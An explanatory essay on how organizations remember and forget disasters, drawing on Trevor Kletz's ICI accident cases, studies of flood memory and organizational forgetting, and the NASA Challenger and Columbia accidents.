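# How institutions remember past disasters through investigation boards, teaching and commemoration

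## What does it mean for an organization to remember a disaster?

Institutional memory is knowledge of past events that still shapes what an organization does after the people who lived through them have left. In hazardous industries, the events that matter most are accidents. The best-known writer on how companies forget accidents is Trevor Kletz (1922–2013), who worked for 38 years at Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries and became safety adviser to its petrochemicals division. His *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) describes accidents that companies had suffered more than once. In its opening lines, which Mellin and Bond quote in *Learning Lessons from Accidents*, Kletz argues that industrial accidents "occur because we do not use the knowledge that is available", though outsiders may suppose that nobody knows how to prevent them. Individuals learn, but they take their knowledge with them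 when they leave.

*Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years* (Kletz, 1976), an issue of the safety newsletter Kletz wrote at ICI, includes a case of two fatal accidents 200 yards apart. In 1948 the staff of a pilot plant were processing a vegetable oil that set solid below 20°C when a sample line stopped flowing. The chargehand (the lead operator) suspected a plug of solid material and tried to blow it clear. A loose vent pipe swung round and hit him on the head, and he later died. The vent line was unheated, and the investigators' main recommendation was that plants handling such materials should have enough heating. In 1968 operators nearby were blowing compressed air through the line into a storage tank whose contents melted at 100°C. A steam coil heated the tank but not its vent, which had plugged. The air, at 80 pounds per square inch, burst the tank, which was designed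 for 5, and killed two men. A different part of the company ran that area, and nobody involved had heard of the earlier death.

According to New Scientist's *Safety and the short-term memory* (1993), a review of the book, Kletz described four serious accidents that recurred in the same company ten or more years later, though not always in the same part of it. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) lists four major accidents between 2013 and 2020, in Texas, Germany, France and Spain, whose relevant lessons were already in public reports of older incidents. Such lists show that known accidents recur, but measuring how fast organizations forget requires other kinds of data, because a plant where somebody remembered produces no accident report, and after an explosion a determined searcher can usually find an older one that resembles it. Kletz himself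 ended the 1976 newsletter by warning against the temptation to pick from the past only the events that support one's views.

Organizational forgetting means that an organization loses or stops using a lesson it had learned and acted on. This differs from failing to learn, where the organization never understood the accident. A witness is anyone who was working in the organization or field when the disaster happened, even if they were not at the scene.

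A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, by luck or because a safeguard held. Kletz (2008), in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*, thought the name misleading and called such events near accidents. Examples include the escalator fires on the London Underground, which happened about 20 times a year from 1958 to 1987, according to the New Scientist review. Staff called them "smoulderings", nobody died in one, and the view grew that none could become serious. Then in 1987 a dropped match ignited grease and dust under an escalator at King's Cross station, and 31 people died.

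An investigation board is a permanent public body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes, without assigning legal blame or making rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates airline crashes, is a familiar example. Its main tool is the safety recommendation, a formal request that a named body, such as a regulator, airline or manufacturer, make a specific change. The board keeps a public record of whether the change has happened.

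### Where a lesson can be stored

"Organisations have no memory" became Kletz's slogan. Macleod (2020), in *Stories to keep us safe*, traces a version of it to an article Kletz published in 1983, but Kletz had already printed the words in 1976, among the comments of ICI staff who had met to discuss old accidents. The slogan is hard to dispute if taken literally, because an organization has no brain. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, report that scholars' opinions on organizational memory range from treating it as a mere metaphor to treating organizations as entities capable of thought.

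In the standard account, published in 1991, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that people can use in present decisions. They named five "retention bins" where this information is kept: the recollections of individuals, the organization's culture, the logic by which it turns inputs into outputs, its structure, and the physical layout of the workplace.

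Walsh and Ungson's list needs adapting for disasters. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, noted that it left out internal archives such as databases and paper files, and took this for an oversight. For most safety lessons, work processes, structure and layout can be reduced to the rules people follow and the equipment they use. An investigation board outside the airline often has the fullest knowledge of a crash. That leaves five stores: people, documents, rules and equipment, permanent bodies, and teaching and ritual. This list is a way of sorting cases and has had little testing. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study, and that few researchers had tried to supply one since. Their own survey of 122 people in German-speaking firms linked organizational memory to the habit of writing knowledge down, but it relied on self-reports.

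People remember the most detail, including much that never reached a report, but an organization keeps this knowledge for the shortest time because people retire, are made redundant or transfer. The 1948 death at ICI was rediscovered only because a long-serving employee vaguely recalled it, and finding the written report took a long search.

A report can outlast its authors, but it has no effect on anyone's work if it sits unused in a cabinet. To keep reports in use, engineers build lesson libraries, which are searchable collections of past accidents and their lessons. One current example, the *Lessons Learned Database* of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), exists because of two of Kletz's sayings.

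Rules and equipment can protect people who know nothing about the accident that prompted them. An operator who has never heard of a plugged vent is safer if the vent has a heater. But rules and equipment usually come without an explanation, and people repeal a rule or redesign a building when they can't see what it is for. After a propylene fire badly burned four men in 1956, ICI spent £300,000 on changes, which included moving the pumps into an open-sided building where small leaks would disperse. Designers of new plants also used open-sided buildings until 1968, when one team enclosed a compressor house almost completely to spare a neighboring workshop the noise. According to Kletz, they had forgotten why the others were open. The builders finished just as the report came out on an explosion that had killed four men at another badly ventilated compressor house, and the walls quickly came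 down again. Kletz wanted every standard to carry a note explaining why it existed. Firms can also discard standards to save money. In 2013 a contributor to tce, a magazine for chemical engineers, complained that reputable firms had done this with in-house standards built on their staff's experience, but the contributor was giving an opinion and didn't say how many firms had done it.

A permanent body, such as an investigation board or a company's safety department, employs people to look after the other stores. They keep the files and follow up the recommendations, and when one of them retires, a successor can fill the post. This costs money every year, and the spending looks hardest to justify after a long run without accidents, so budget cuts are the main threat. Kletz's newsletter depended much more on its individual writer. It ran to 171 issues from 1968, and by the mid-1970s about 2,500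 people received it, many of them outside ICI. After Kletz retired in 1982, his successor wrote it for another 18 months and then retired early. Kletz records that the newsletter stopped at that point.

Teaching and ritual include training courses, case discussions and commemoration through anniversaries, memorials, museums and preserved wreckage. The 1976 newsletter grew out of teaching. Nearly every week from January to August, a group of ICI managers and engineers had met to discuss the old accidents and write their own recommendations. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016), a journal of industrial accidents, devoted an issue to anniversaries, including the centenary of a disaster at Faversham in England. Commemoration depends on repetition, but a yearly talk can become so routine that people may sit through it without connecting it to their work.

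### Recording, recall and action

For a lesson to prevent an accident, people have to record it in one of these stores, recall it when a relevant decision comes up, and act on it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Wood and colleagues instead divide the process into investigation, reporting, dissemination and implementation, which traces the lesson from the accident onward. Recall comes at the end of that sequence, when an engineer working on a drawing or a work permit may not suspect that there is anything to look up.

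The use of slip-plates is a simple lesson to follow. A slip-plate is a solid metal plate that fitters insert at a joint in a pipe to close it off. A valve also closes a pipe, but valves leak and people leave them open. In 1928 workers at ICI's Billingham factory were altering a gas main three feet across, with only a closed valve between them and the gas-holder. The valve was leaking, and when one of the men struck a match to see what he was doing, the gas exploded and killed one of them. The investigators looked beyond the match to the valve. They wrote that nobody should rely absolutely on a gas valve, and added, "A slip-plate is easy to insert and absolutely reliable."

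The recording went well in that case, but it does not always. In 1965 an ICI operator began to open the door of a pressure filter before letting the pressure out, and the door crushed him. The layout of the job made such a slip almost inevitable, but the company did not fully recognize this and changed less than it would have done a decade later. In 1974 a tanker driver opened a manhole cover under pressure and died in much the same way. Kletz counted this as a repeat in which the lessons "were not learnt at the time", so there was less to forget.

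The organization had recorded the slip-plate lesson but failed to recall it. By 1967 the practice had lapsed, and Kletz could not find out when or why. A fitter dismantling a large pump took off a cover while the suction valve was open, and hot oil came out and caught fire. Three men died, by Kletz's count in *Safety Newsletter Number 10*. Everyone had completely forgotten the 1928 report, which Kletz later came across in the files.

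Mellin and Bond compare the problem to spelling, where some writers never open the dictionary because they don't know they have made a mistake. They were not certain that people drawing up permits or designs would consult an accident database, so they suggested software that would flag relevant accidents while the engineer worked. Recall can go smoothly in other settings. Ackerman and Halverson studied a telephone hotline for employees' questions about benefits. In the first moments of one call, the agent drew on her own memory, a call-tracking system, a staff phone list, a second database and a piece of scrap paper. Most of her skill lay in knowing where to look. But her callers tended to ask the same things, and their questions prompted her to search. A pump that needs slip-plates looks like any other pump, so an engineer may not realize there is anything to look up.

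People may also know about an accident and not see that it concerns them. ICI widely publicized the 1969 explosion of ethylene in an unventilated compressor house, but in 1971 hydrogen exploded in another, because many people believed that hydrogen, unlike ethylene, would disperse. People are even less likely to see the relevance of an accident at another company. CCPS's *Are We Reliving Past Incidents?* (2014), a one-page bulletin for plant staff, describes fires at storage tanks in Georgia in 1995 and Norway in 2007. At both sites the designers had fitted a carbon filter to catch vapor, but had overlooked the heat that carbon gives off when it absorbs vapor and had put no flame arrester between the filter and the tank.

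After the 1967 fire, ICI made it a rule that equipment going to maintenance had to be slip-plated or physically disconnected, unless fitting slip-plates would take as long and be as dangerous as the job itself. The rule helped staff remember the lesson, at least for a while, but they still had to act on it. In May 1969 Kletz reminded the division of the rule and listed accidents it would have prevented, including a gas escape that killed one man and an explosion at another company that killed two. Three issues later, in *Safety Newsletter Number 13*, Kletz reported that one works had been using slip-plates that were too thin. A quarter-inch plate in a large line at several hundred pounds per square inch may stretch or even burst. The staff there had remembered the lesson and acted on it, but they still could not rely on the pipe being safely isolated.

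An organization can remember a hazard and still handle it badly. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, staff had noticed a leaking isolation valve fifteen months before the fire of March 1987 and had decided to work on it during a scheduled shutdown. *The Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery. 13th March 1987*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, identifies a gap in the planning. Senior staff worked out how to isolate the flare system while keeping running units connected, but did not consider the details of removing the valve. In *Remembering Trevor Kletz*, a former regulator who writes at Human Factors 101 says that many companies confuse communicating a lesson with learning it. He argues that a lesson is learned only when something changes, for instance when engineers make a repeat impossible.

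The same questions about recording, recall and action arise in seven much larger disasters:

- Tenerife, March 27, 1977: two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in the Canary Islands and 583 people died, the most in any aviation accident.
- Bhopal, December 2–3, 1984: a pesticide plant in India leaked toxic methyl isocyanate over the city at night, killing thousands.
- Japan Airlines 123, August 12, 1985: a faulty repair to a Boeing 747's rear pressure bulkhead gave way, and 520 of the 524 people aboard died.
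- Challenger, January 28, 1986: a seal in a booster rocket failed, and the space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch with seven astronauts aboard.
- TWA 800, July 17, 1996: fuel vapor exploded in a tank of a Boeing 747 off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people aboard.
- Columbia, February 1, 2003: foam insulation had damaged the space shuttle's wing at launch, and it broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.
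- Washington, January 29, 2025: an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

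## How fast are disasters forgotten, and why?

To measure how fast people forget a disaster, researchers need to track what many communities or firms did after it, including those that never had a second one. The longest such record comes from the Czech lands, where village founders had to decide how close to the water to build.

### Seven floods and 1,293 settlements

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, compared the sites of 1,293 towns and villages founded shortly before or after an extreme flood. They chose seven floods on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, in 1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845. All were larger than hydrologists expect once in a century except the flood of 1501, which the researchers included because of its estimated flow. They compared settlements founded in the two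 25-year periods after each flood, which they treated as generations, with a baseline of settlements founded in the 25 years before it. They used a larger set of 1,637 places to follow a third and fourth generation.

Old villages are hard to date because a place may have stood for decades before anyone wrote its name down. The researchers checked written dates against archaeological finds and dropped places where the oldest finds were younger than the first written mention. They considered the written record accurate enough from 1600 onward.

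The researchers measured flood risk in two ways. For every settlement, they measured the height of its historical center above the nearest point on a watercourse. For 252 settlements in valleys with official flood maps, they also checked whether the center lay inside the 100-year flood zone. For comparison, they placed imaginary villages at random on the map, 99 times for each period. Real villages nearly always stood lower than the random ones, because people wanted to live near water.

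In the first 25 years after a flood, founders built new settlements higher above the water than before. In the next 25 years they returned to about the old height, and the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. A statistical model in which height rose and then fell fitted the data better than one with a steady trend (p = 0.015). Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses. They think the chronicles that preserved a record of the flood after the witnesses died had little influence on where ordinary people built.

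The height data support the rise and fall better than they support this explanation. Fanta and colleagues used the rest of the Czech lands as a control area, and the rise there was larger than in the Vltava basin. If the Vltava floods had caused the rise, one would expect it to be larger in the basin. They reply that many of these floods also struck rivers in the control area. That is plausible, but it leaves them without an unflooded region for comparison, so they cannot rule out some other change that affected settlement across the whole country. The flood maps give weaker support. The share of new settlements inside flood zones did not change significantly after the floods, although the paper's conclusion claims an effect on both measures.

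Nobody recorded why the founders chose their sites, either. They may have remembered the flood and decided that daily access to water was worth a disaster every few generations. Population growth may also have left them no safer land. Fanta and colleagues concede both points. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that memory died with the witnesses, since a child of ten at the time of a flood was only 35 when the second generation began. Many witnesses could still have been alive when people started building on lower ground. Perhaps they were outnumbered or had themselves stopped worrying, but 25-year periods are too coarse to tell.

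Even so, the villages are a useful baseline because most of their inhabitants had to rely on what older people told them. They had no systematic flood records and no permanent body to warn people founding a new settlement. Some towns marked flood heights on walls, but the researchers did not test whether the marks helped.

### Half-lives

A return within two generations is a rough answer to "how fast?". Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, estimated an annual rate for Dresden, a German city on the Elbe, with river records from 1798 to 2013. In their model, awareness is the share of households in the floodplain that know they are at risk. It jumps when a flood causes losses, and in the years between floods it shrinks by a constant proportion. Mathematicians call this exponential decay:

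A(t) = A₀ × e^(−μt)

Here A₀ is awareness just after the flood, t is the number of years since, and μ is the rate of forgetting. Awareness halves after ln 2 / μ years. Barendrecht and colleagues estimated μ at 0.04 a year, which gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.04, or about 17 years. At that rate, a quarter of the awareness is left after 34 years and an eighth after 51. Earlier literature on floods had put the half-life at 7 to 10 years, a rate of 0.07 to 0.10 a year.

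Dresden had no damaging flood from the 1940s until 2002, and by then awareness in the model had fallen almost to zero. After 2002 households took precautions, such as water barriers and interior fittings that could withstand flooding. The modeled loss from the 2013 flood was €112 million, compared with €166 million in 2002. But awareness had almost no influence on how much people built in the floodplain, so judging memory only by the location of houses, as the Czech researchers had to do with their villages, would have missed most of it in Dresden.

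The 17-year half-life rests on little data. Interviewers asked about awareness only after the floods of 2002, 2006 and 2013, when they reached 300, 21 and 117 households respectively. When Barendrecht and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it underestimated how fast society forgets if the observations came only from the end of the period. They warn that Dresden's true half-life may be closer to 7 to 10 years. They also assumed that forgetting is exponential, so the study is not evidence that it is. They likewise required in advance that precautions decay more slowly than awareness, so only the length of the half-life for precautions, 34.5 years, came from the data.

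Employee turnover produces a similar curve by simple arithmetic. Suppose that every witness is equally likely to leave in any given year, with probability q. The share still there after t years is (1 − q)^t. Seventeen years, which is also the gap between the losses of Challenger and Columbia, gives:

- at 5% annual turnover, 0.95^17 = 0.42, so 42% of the witnesses remain;
- at 10% annual turnover, 0.90^17 = 0.17, so 17% remain.

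These shares matter most in small groups, where one person who remembers may be enough. Suppose an organization stays the same size and replaces everyone who leaves with someone too young to be a witness. If five of its staff are picked at random to review a design 17 years after the disaster, the chance that none of them is a witness is about 7% at the lower turnover rate and 40% at the higher.

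Real departures are less even. The oldest staff retire first, and they are likely to include the managers who made the decisions before the accident. Seventeen years later, someone who was 50 at the time has probably left, while someone who was a trainee may have 25 years still to work. The number of witnesses remaining also doesn't measure how much is remembered, since a witness may have taught a successor before leaving, and one who stays may remember badly. Fanta and colleagues cite research that found memories of the September 11 attacks had become inconsistent within a year.

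### What drug makers and rocket builders retained

Few studies have followed firms through a disaster and its aftermath. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a theory from the two space shuttle accidents and tested it on every drug company that introduced a federally approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could be the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, the regulator's refusal to approve a new one, or a new boxed warning on a label.

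Because the researchers could not observe attention directly, they treated drug testing and scientific articles about clinical trials as signs of a focus on safety, and patent applications as signs of a focus on innovation. After a serious error, companies ran more and larger trials, published more about them and applied for significantly fewer patents. Both effects then faded. UT Austin News does not report the size of these changes or give a number of years to compare with Dresden's half-life.

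A company that runs more trials after an error may not have learned anything, since a regulator may have demanded them. But in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), Polidoro writes that the focus on safety extended to the company's other products, which suggests a general change of attitude. The later decline is harder to interpret, because a company that has answered the questions about its drugs has good reason to run fewer trials and would appear to be forgetting on these measures.

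Rocket launches offer a more direct measure, because they plainly succeed or fail. Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), analyzed more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They asked whether an organization's past successes and failures predicted the result of its next launch, and added a term for knowledge depreciation, the idea that experience loses value with age. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, trace this idea to a 1990 paper by the management scholar Linda Argote and colleagues. With depreciation, each launch counts for less every year, so one from 20 years ago counts for less than last month's. The analyst looks for the rate of decline that best fits the results.

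Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. If those rates held steady, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

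Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, give a reason to be careful with these figures. They name the launch study among several that predict the next result from running totals of successes and failures. To test this approach, they simulated data in which failures were random and nobody learned anything. The standard analysis still found learning from failure far more often than would be expected by chance.

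The problem comes from how the totals grow. Between two failures, the number of past successes rises while the number of past failures stays fixed. The next failure therefore always comes when the success count is at its highest for that stretch, which makes success appear dangerous. Since the overall failure rate is not rising, past failures must then appear protective.

Bennett and Snyder then examined 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. Judging by running totals, transplant centers appeared to learn from their patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. They also found no sign that a patient's death within a day of surgery improved the next patient's chances at the same center. The next patient's risk was if anything higher, though the margin of error was wide. They don't claim to refute the earlier studies, which used various other controls.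 A launch failure also sets off a much longer inquiry than most deaths in surgery. Still, the retention rates come from the same family of models, and they are much less certain than "89%" makes them sound.

With that caution, the rates can go side by side. The last column assumes that each stays constant for 17 years.

| What fades | Half-life | Left after 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from launch successes (Madsen and Desai) | about 8 months | almost nothing |
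| Knowledge from launch failures (Madsen and Desai) | about 6 years | 14% |
| Witnesses at 10% annual turnover | 6.6 years | 17% |
| Flood awareness, earlier literature | 7 to 10 years | 19–31% |
| Witnesses at 5% annual turnover | 13.5 years | 42% |
| Flood awareness in Dresden (Barendrecht and colleagues) | about 17 years | about half |
| Household flood precautions in Dresden (Barendrecht and colleagues) | 34.5 years | 71% |

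The rows describe different things, from names on a payroll to answers in a telephone interview, so averaging them would make no sense. But apart from the first and last rows, the half-lives range from about 6 to 17 years, well within one working life.

A new company can have failures like earlier ones without having forgotten anything. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that some of the causes resembled failures of rockets that had first flown decades earlier. Slower forgetting inside each organization would not have helped SpaceX, because those earlier failures had happened to others.

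### Four causes of forgetting

Turnover is the easiest cause to understand, but it cannot explain all of the forgetting. The drug data cover only eight years. If 10% of staff left each year, 43% of those who witnessed an error in the first year would still be at the company in the last. Turnover also doesn't obviously explain why patent applications recover as safety work declines. UT Austin News lists turnover, reorganization and new leadership among the causes, but gives no figures for any of them. Writing lessons down and teaching them to recruits should work where turnover is the main problem, but more documents may change little if the people who remember are still at the company.

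People also forget disasters because they take a run without accidents as proof of safety. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, an article for supply-chain managers, Polidoro calls this complacency the most common cause of forgetting, though he gives no data to support the ranking. The mistake is natural because when disasters are rare, a quiet period is weak evidence of safety. A plant with a 1 in 50 chance of a major accident each year has a 71% chance of getting through 17 years without one. If neglect doubles the annual risk to 1 in 25, the chance of 17 quiet years is still 50%. After those quiet years, managers at the neglected plant would have the same clean record as many well-run plants, and could easily conclude that the old precautions were excessive.

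Good safety work can make forgetting worse. Liu and Triantis simulated firms that shift attention between safety and other aims. The firms that dealt with potential errors most diligently had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation added no new data, so it shows that the effect follows from their assumptions but not how strong it is in practice.

An organization may also remember a disaster but give its lesson less weight because it has other goals. Polidoro says a drug company can make two mistakes, launching a harmful product or holding back a sound one. After a disaster, managers fear the first mistake and want proof that a product is safe. As the years pass, they worry more about missed opportunities and start asking for proof that it is unsafe. This explanation fits the drug data better than turnover does, since innovation recovers while caution fades. Polidoro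 told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the older view that a firm can be equally good at both. The Czech founders may have made a similar choice when they moved back toward the water.

The last cause is that regulators, reporters and customers question a company in the months after a serious error, then turn their attention to other events. Polidoro's example is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and federal investigators pressed the company to concentrate on safety. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11. According to Polidoro, court rulings on the second accident found that BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks. Ordinary turnover would not have removed most of the witnesses in five years. But the case is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because a refinery and an offshore rig are different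 operations, and the people running the rig may never have learned the refinery's lesson.

Outside pressure is also the hardest cause to isolate, because it peaks just after an accident, when alarm inside the company is highest, and the two decline together. If outside pressure does matter, a permanent body that keeps asking about the same recommendation for ten years could slow the decline, even in a company where nobody wants to remember the accident.

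### Slow forgetting and useful forgetting

Some evidence points to longer memories. In the Vltava basin, settlements founded in the decades after each flood stood higher above the water as the centuries passed, especially after 1501. Fanta and colleagues admit that this may mean people handed down what they knew, which would contradict their main conclusion. It may also mean that later settlers moved into hillier country, where most sites are well above a stream. In Madsen and Desai's study, knowledge from failure lasted far longer than knowledge from success. Desai said in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that knowledge from failure "stuck around for years". After a failure, people have to search for causes and write them down, which they rarely have to do after a successful launch.

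Management scholars also argue that organizations need to forget some things. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes the accidental loss of knowledge, which costs companies millions of dollars a year, from the forgetting a company often needs to do before it can learn something new. *Investigating unlearning and forgetting in organizations*, a review of the research, shares this view but notes that theoretical papers on the subject clearly outnumber empirical ones. Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, used a simulation to question the common advice that colleagues should not learn from one another too quickly because fast learning supposedly harms an organization's knowledge in the long run. When the simulated workers could forget, slower learning was not always better.

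Forgetting is easiest to justify on safety grounds when the hazard has gone. A plant that has stopped handling a chemical does not need its old precautions, and every obsolete rule makes it a little harder to take the others seriously. Excessive caution can also do harm, as when a drug company frightened by one bad product delays a good one. Polidoro does not think safety should always win, and said of the competing goals that "one isn't necessarily better than the other". But a company can only drop a precaution sensibly if somebody knows what it was for. Kletz wanted every standard to carry an explanatory note, which would help engineers keep the rules that still matter and retire the rest.

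## What did NASA forget between Challenger and Columbia?

Few organizations have had as much help remembering an accident as NASA had after Challenger. President Reagan appointed a commission six days after the accident, and it published a detailed explanation that June. NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months while it redesigned the part that had failed. Seventeen years after Challenger, it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA had still not fixed the organizational causes of the first accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut who helped investigate both accidents, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia.

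### Challenger and the O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters, each built from stacked steel segments, helped launch the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup to the first. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Neither expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The first warning came in 1977, when engineers filled a test casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but the joint opened slightly, which meant the second ring might lose contact with the metal just when it was needed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential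 commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found no reply to either.

In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Managers left this out of the next top-level Flight Readiness Review, the last of a series of meetings where contractors and NASA certified that a shuttle was fit to fly. By March 1984, after more erosion, Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Relying on that margin of about 5%, NASA kept flying and accepted that some rings would erode.

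The test used to check the seals before launch was making the damage more frequent. Technicians forced air into the joint, and they gradually raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes focused hot gas onto the rubber. Only one of the first nine flights, tested at the lower pressures, had damage at a joint between segments, but more than half did after the increase. Thiokol and Marshall both knew of the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

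Two flights in 1985 had worse results. In January, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas got past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how well squeezed rings sprang back. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended. On the April flight, gas burned away 0.171 inches of a primary ring at a nozzle joint, almost twice the calculated maximum, and reached the backup ring.

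Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which required his team to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that they had done so by mistake.

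### The night before the launch

On January 27 forecasters expected the temperature at launch to be in the twenties Fahrenheit, and Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. They recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his company the previous July that a failed joint could kill a crew. Someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't.

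According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by it, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During the break, one of its vice presidents told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favor of launching. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that it would fail and could not do so.

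Some of the evidence the managers needed was in their own records. They looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. The commission also counted the flights without damage. It found that gas had harmed rings at the joints between segments on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been less than 1 in 200. The commission drew its line between warm and cold after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look stronger, and the nozzle joints often suffered damage in warm weather too. Even so, with Challenger's rings at about 31°F, the pattern was a strong reason to wait.

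Late that night, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, which he considered a matter for his own level of management. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. It criticized Marshall for trying to settle serious problems internally. It also called NASA's safety staff "silent" and criticized the agency for having no system that forced every level of management to consider a waiver.

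### Columbia and the foam

Columbia's flaw was in the insulating foam on the external fuel tank. Pieces may have come off on every flight. On about a tenth of the flights with usable evidence, the lost foam included some from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The design did not allow for foam loss. But launch and re-entry always damaged some of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had budgeted for replacing them from the start, so foam strikes looked like another maintenance cost.

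In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp on the shuttle's external tank struck one of the boosters. It was the first known loss from the ramp in ten years. Managers had classed every earlier case as an In-Flight Anomaly, but they gave this one a lower status. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

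Columbia took off in January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later foam struck its left wing. The launch footage was too poor to show whether the foam had done any damage. During the 16-day flight, engineers tried three times to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers cancelled the effort or failed to pass the request on, and the engineers got no pictures. Without them, the engineers could not show that the wing had a hole, and managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the mission. The engineers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who had lacked the data to prove that cold O-rings would fail. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the orbiter broke apart.

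### How damage became normal

The parallels between the two accidents fill a chapter of the board's report called "History As Cause". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, credits most of it to the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In a 1996 book on Challenger, she had named the process that she thought led to the launch. She called it the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused harm. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes it, the process went through these steps:

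1. Damage appears that the design does not allow for, so the first case violates the specification.
2. Engineers study it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and recommend flying on, sometimes with a temporary fix.
3. Their decision becomes a precedent. When similar damage appears again, engineers take it as confirmation of their analysis and no longer as a warning.
4. A shuttle comes back safely with worse damage. Engineers add the case to their experience and raise the limit of what they will accept.
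5. Managers lower the official status of the problem, and it gets less time and money, even for the tests that might show how dangerous it is.

Each flight without an incident seemed to show that the danger had passed. Engineers also examined the incidents one at a time, which made a trend hard to see. The two most similar incidents were the cold launch of January 1985 and the foam strike of October 2002. Both alarmed engineers at first, but analysts then decided that the damage was tolerable and the conditions were unlikely to recur.

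Vaughan had developed her explanation from Challenger before writing the chapter, so the board's use of it for Columbia was not an independent test. Shuttles also returned with many anomalies, most of which never caused a disaster. Investigators who start from a wreck will find the anomaly that mattered, but they learn little about how often engineers were right to accept one.

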